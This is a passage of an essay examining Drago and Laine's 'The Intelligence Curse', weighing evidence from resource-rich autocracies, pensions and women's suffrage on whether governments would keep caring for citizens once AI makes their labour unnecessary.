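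Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much citizens' welfare can depend on a ruler's reasons for caring about them. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in some oil-rich autocracies to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, which gave him a strong reason to win people over.

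This complicates the idea that states look after people because they need their work. Oman could have lived on oil without educating most Omanis, but it couldn't safely ignore them. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also point out that a ruler who gave in to such a threat could return to repression once it passed.

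Readers of the LessWrong forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* raised other objections. One was disbelief in the standard account of the resource curse. Another was that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone, so its effect on jobs would hardly matter. Drago and Laine expect several competing AI powers instead of one, and slower progress because robots and factories take time to build. Even if full automation would be that dangerous, governments could come to depend mainly on AI companies well before it happened.

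Others object that culture and institutions have their own influence. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that these can resist economic incentives for a long time, but argues from history that incentives usually prevail. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. The example supports Tilly's view that it matters whom an army needs. But the Roman Empire, which also had iron weapons and a mass infantry, was ruled by emperors and had millions of slaves.

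Drago and Laine propose strengthening democratic institutions and building technology that keeps people economically useful, because they don't expect the institutions to remain stable on their own. Such technology would certainly delay displacement. But better tools wouldn't make a worker necessary if an AI agent could do her job equally well without her.

### Supporting people who don't work

Modern states already spend large sums on people whose work they don't need, so usefulness can't be the only reason governments look after people. In the United States, Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, takes up about a fifth of federal spending.

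British governments have recently treated pensioners better than many people of working age. Since 2011 the basic state pension has normally risen each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 percent. In 2016 the government froze most working-age benefits for four years, during which it raised the basic pension by about 11 percent. Many recipients of the frozen benefits had jobs, so usefulness to the economy can't explain the difference.

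Some of it is probably explained by pensioners' votes, and some by workers' own expectations, since most expect to draw a pension and fewer expect to need housing benefit. British pensioners are protected by both their votes and workers' expectations, so their case can't show which matters more.

Women's suffrage is a cleaner test of what votes can do on their own. In a 2008 study, the economist Grant Miller compared American states that gave women the vote at different times. He found that local spending on public health rose by about a third soon afterwards and that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent. Politicians had more reason to care what women wanted, even though women had not become more useful to employers or tax collectors. This is good evidence that explicit control can improve people's lives without any change in how much the economy needs them.

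Groups that fewer voters expect to join have fared worse than pensioners. In 1996 Congress left Social Security pensions alone but replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with a more limited programme. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American research institute, calculated that the old programme reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996, and its replacement reached 21 in 2020. Congress also barred many new legal immigrants, who couldn't vote, from several benefits for five years.

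AI would change both kinds of protection. A 30-year-old worker who pays for today's pensions expects younger workers to pay for hers. The owner of an AI company has no reason to expect she will ever live on a state income, so she might resent paying for other people's. On the other hand, if AI replaced nearly all workers, most voters would already depend on the state rather than having to imagine it, so a party that promised to cut their income would lose badly.

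People in that position would have enough votes to win elections, but a government could ignore the result. Pensioners today can do little to prevent that themselves, but they have never had to defend an election alone. If a government cancelled one now, workers could strike, taxpayers could stop paying their taxes, and soldiers could refuse to fire on protesters.

A legislature could, however, require automated police and weapons to refuse any order that a court had ruled unlawful, and they might do so more dependably than frightened soldiers. But somebody would have to design them that way and prevent the government from changing them later. A legislature could most easily insist on this while the government still depended on human soldiers.
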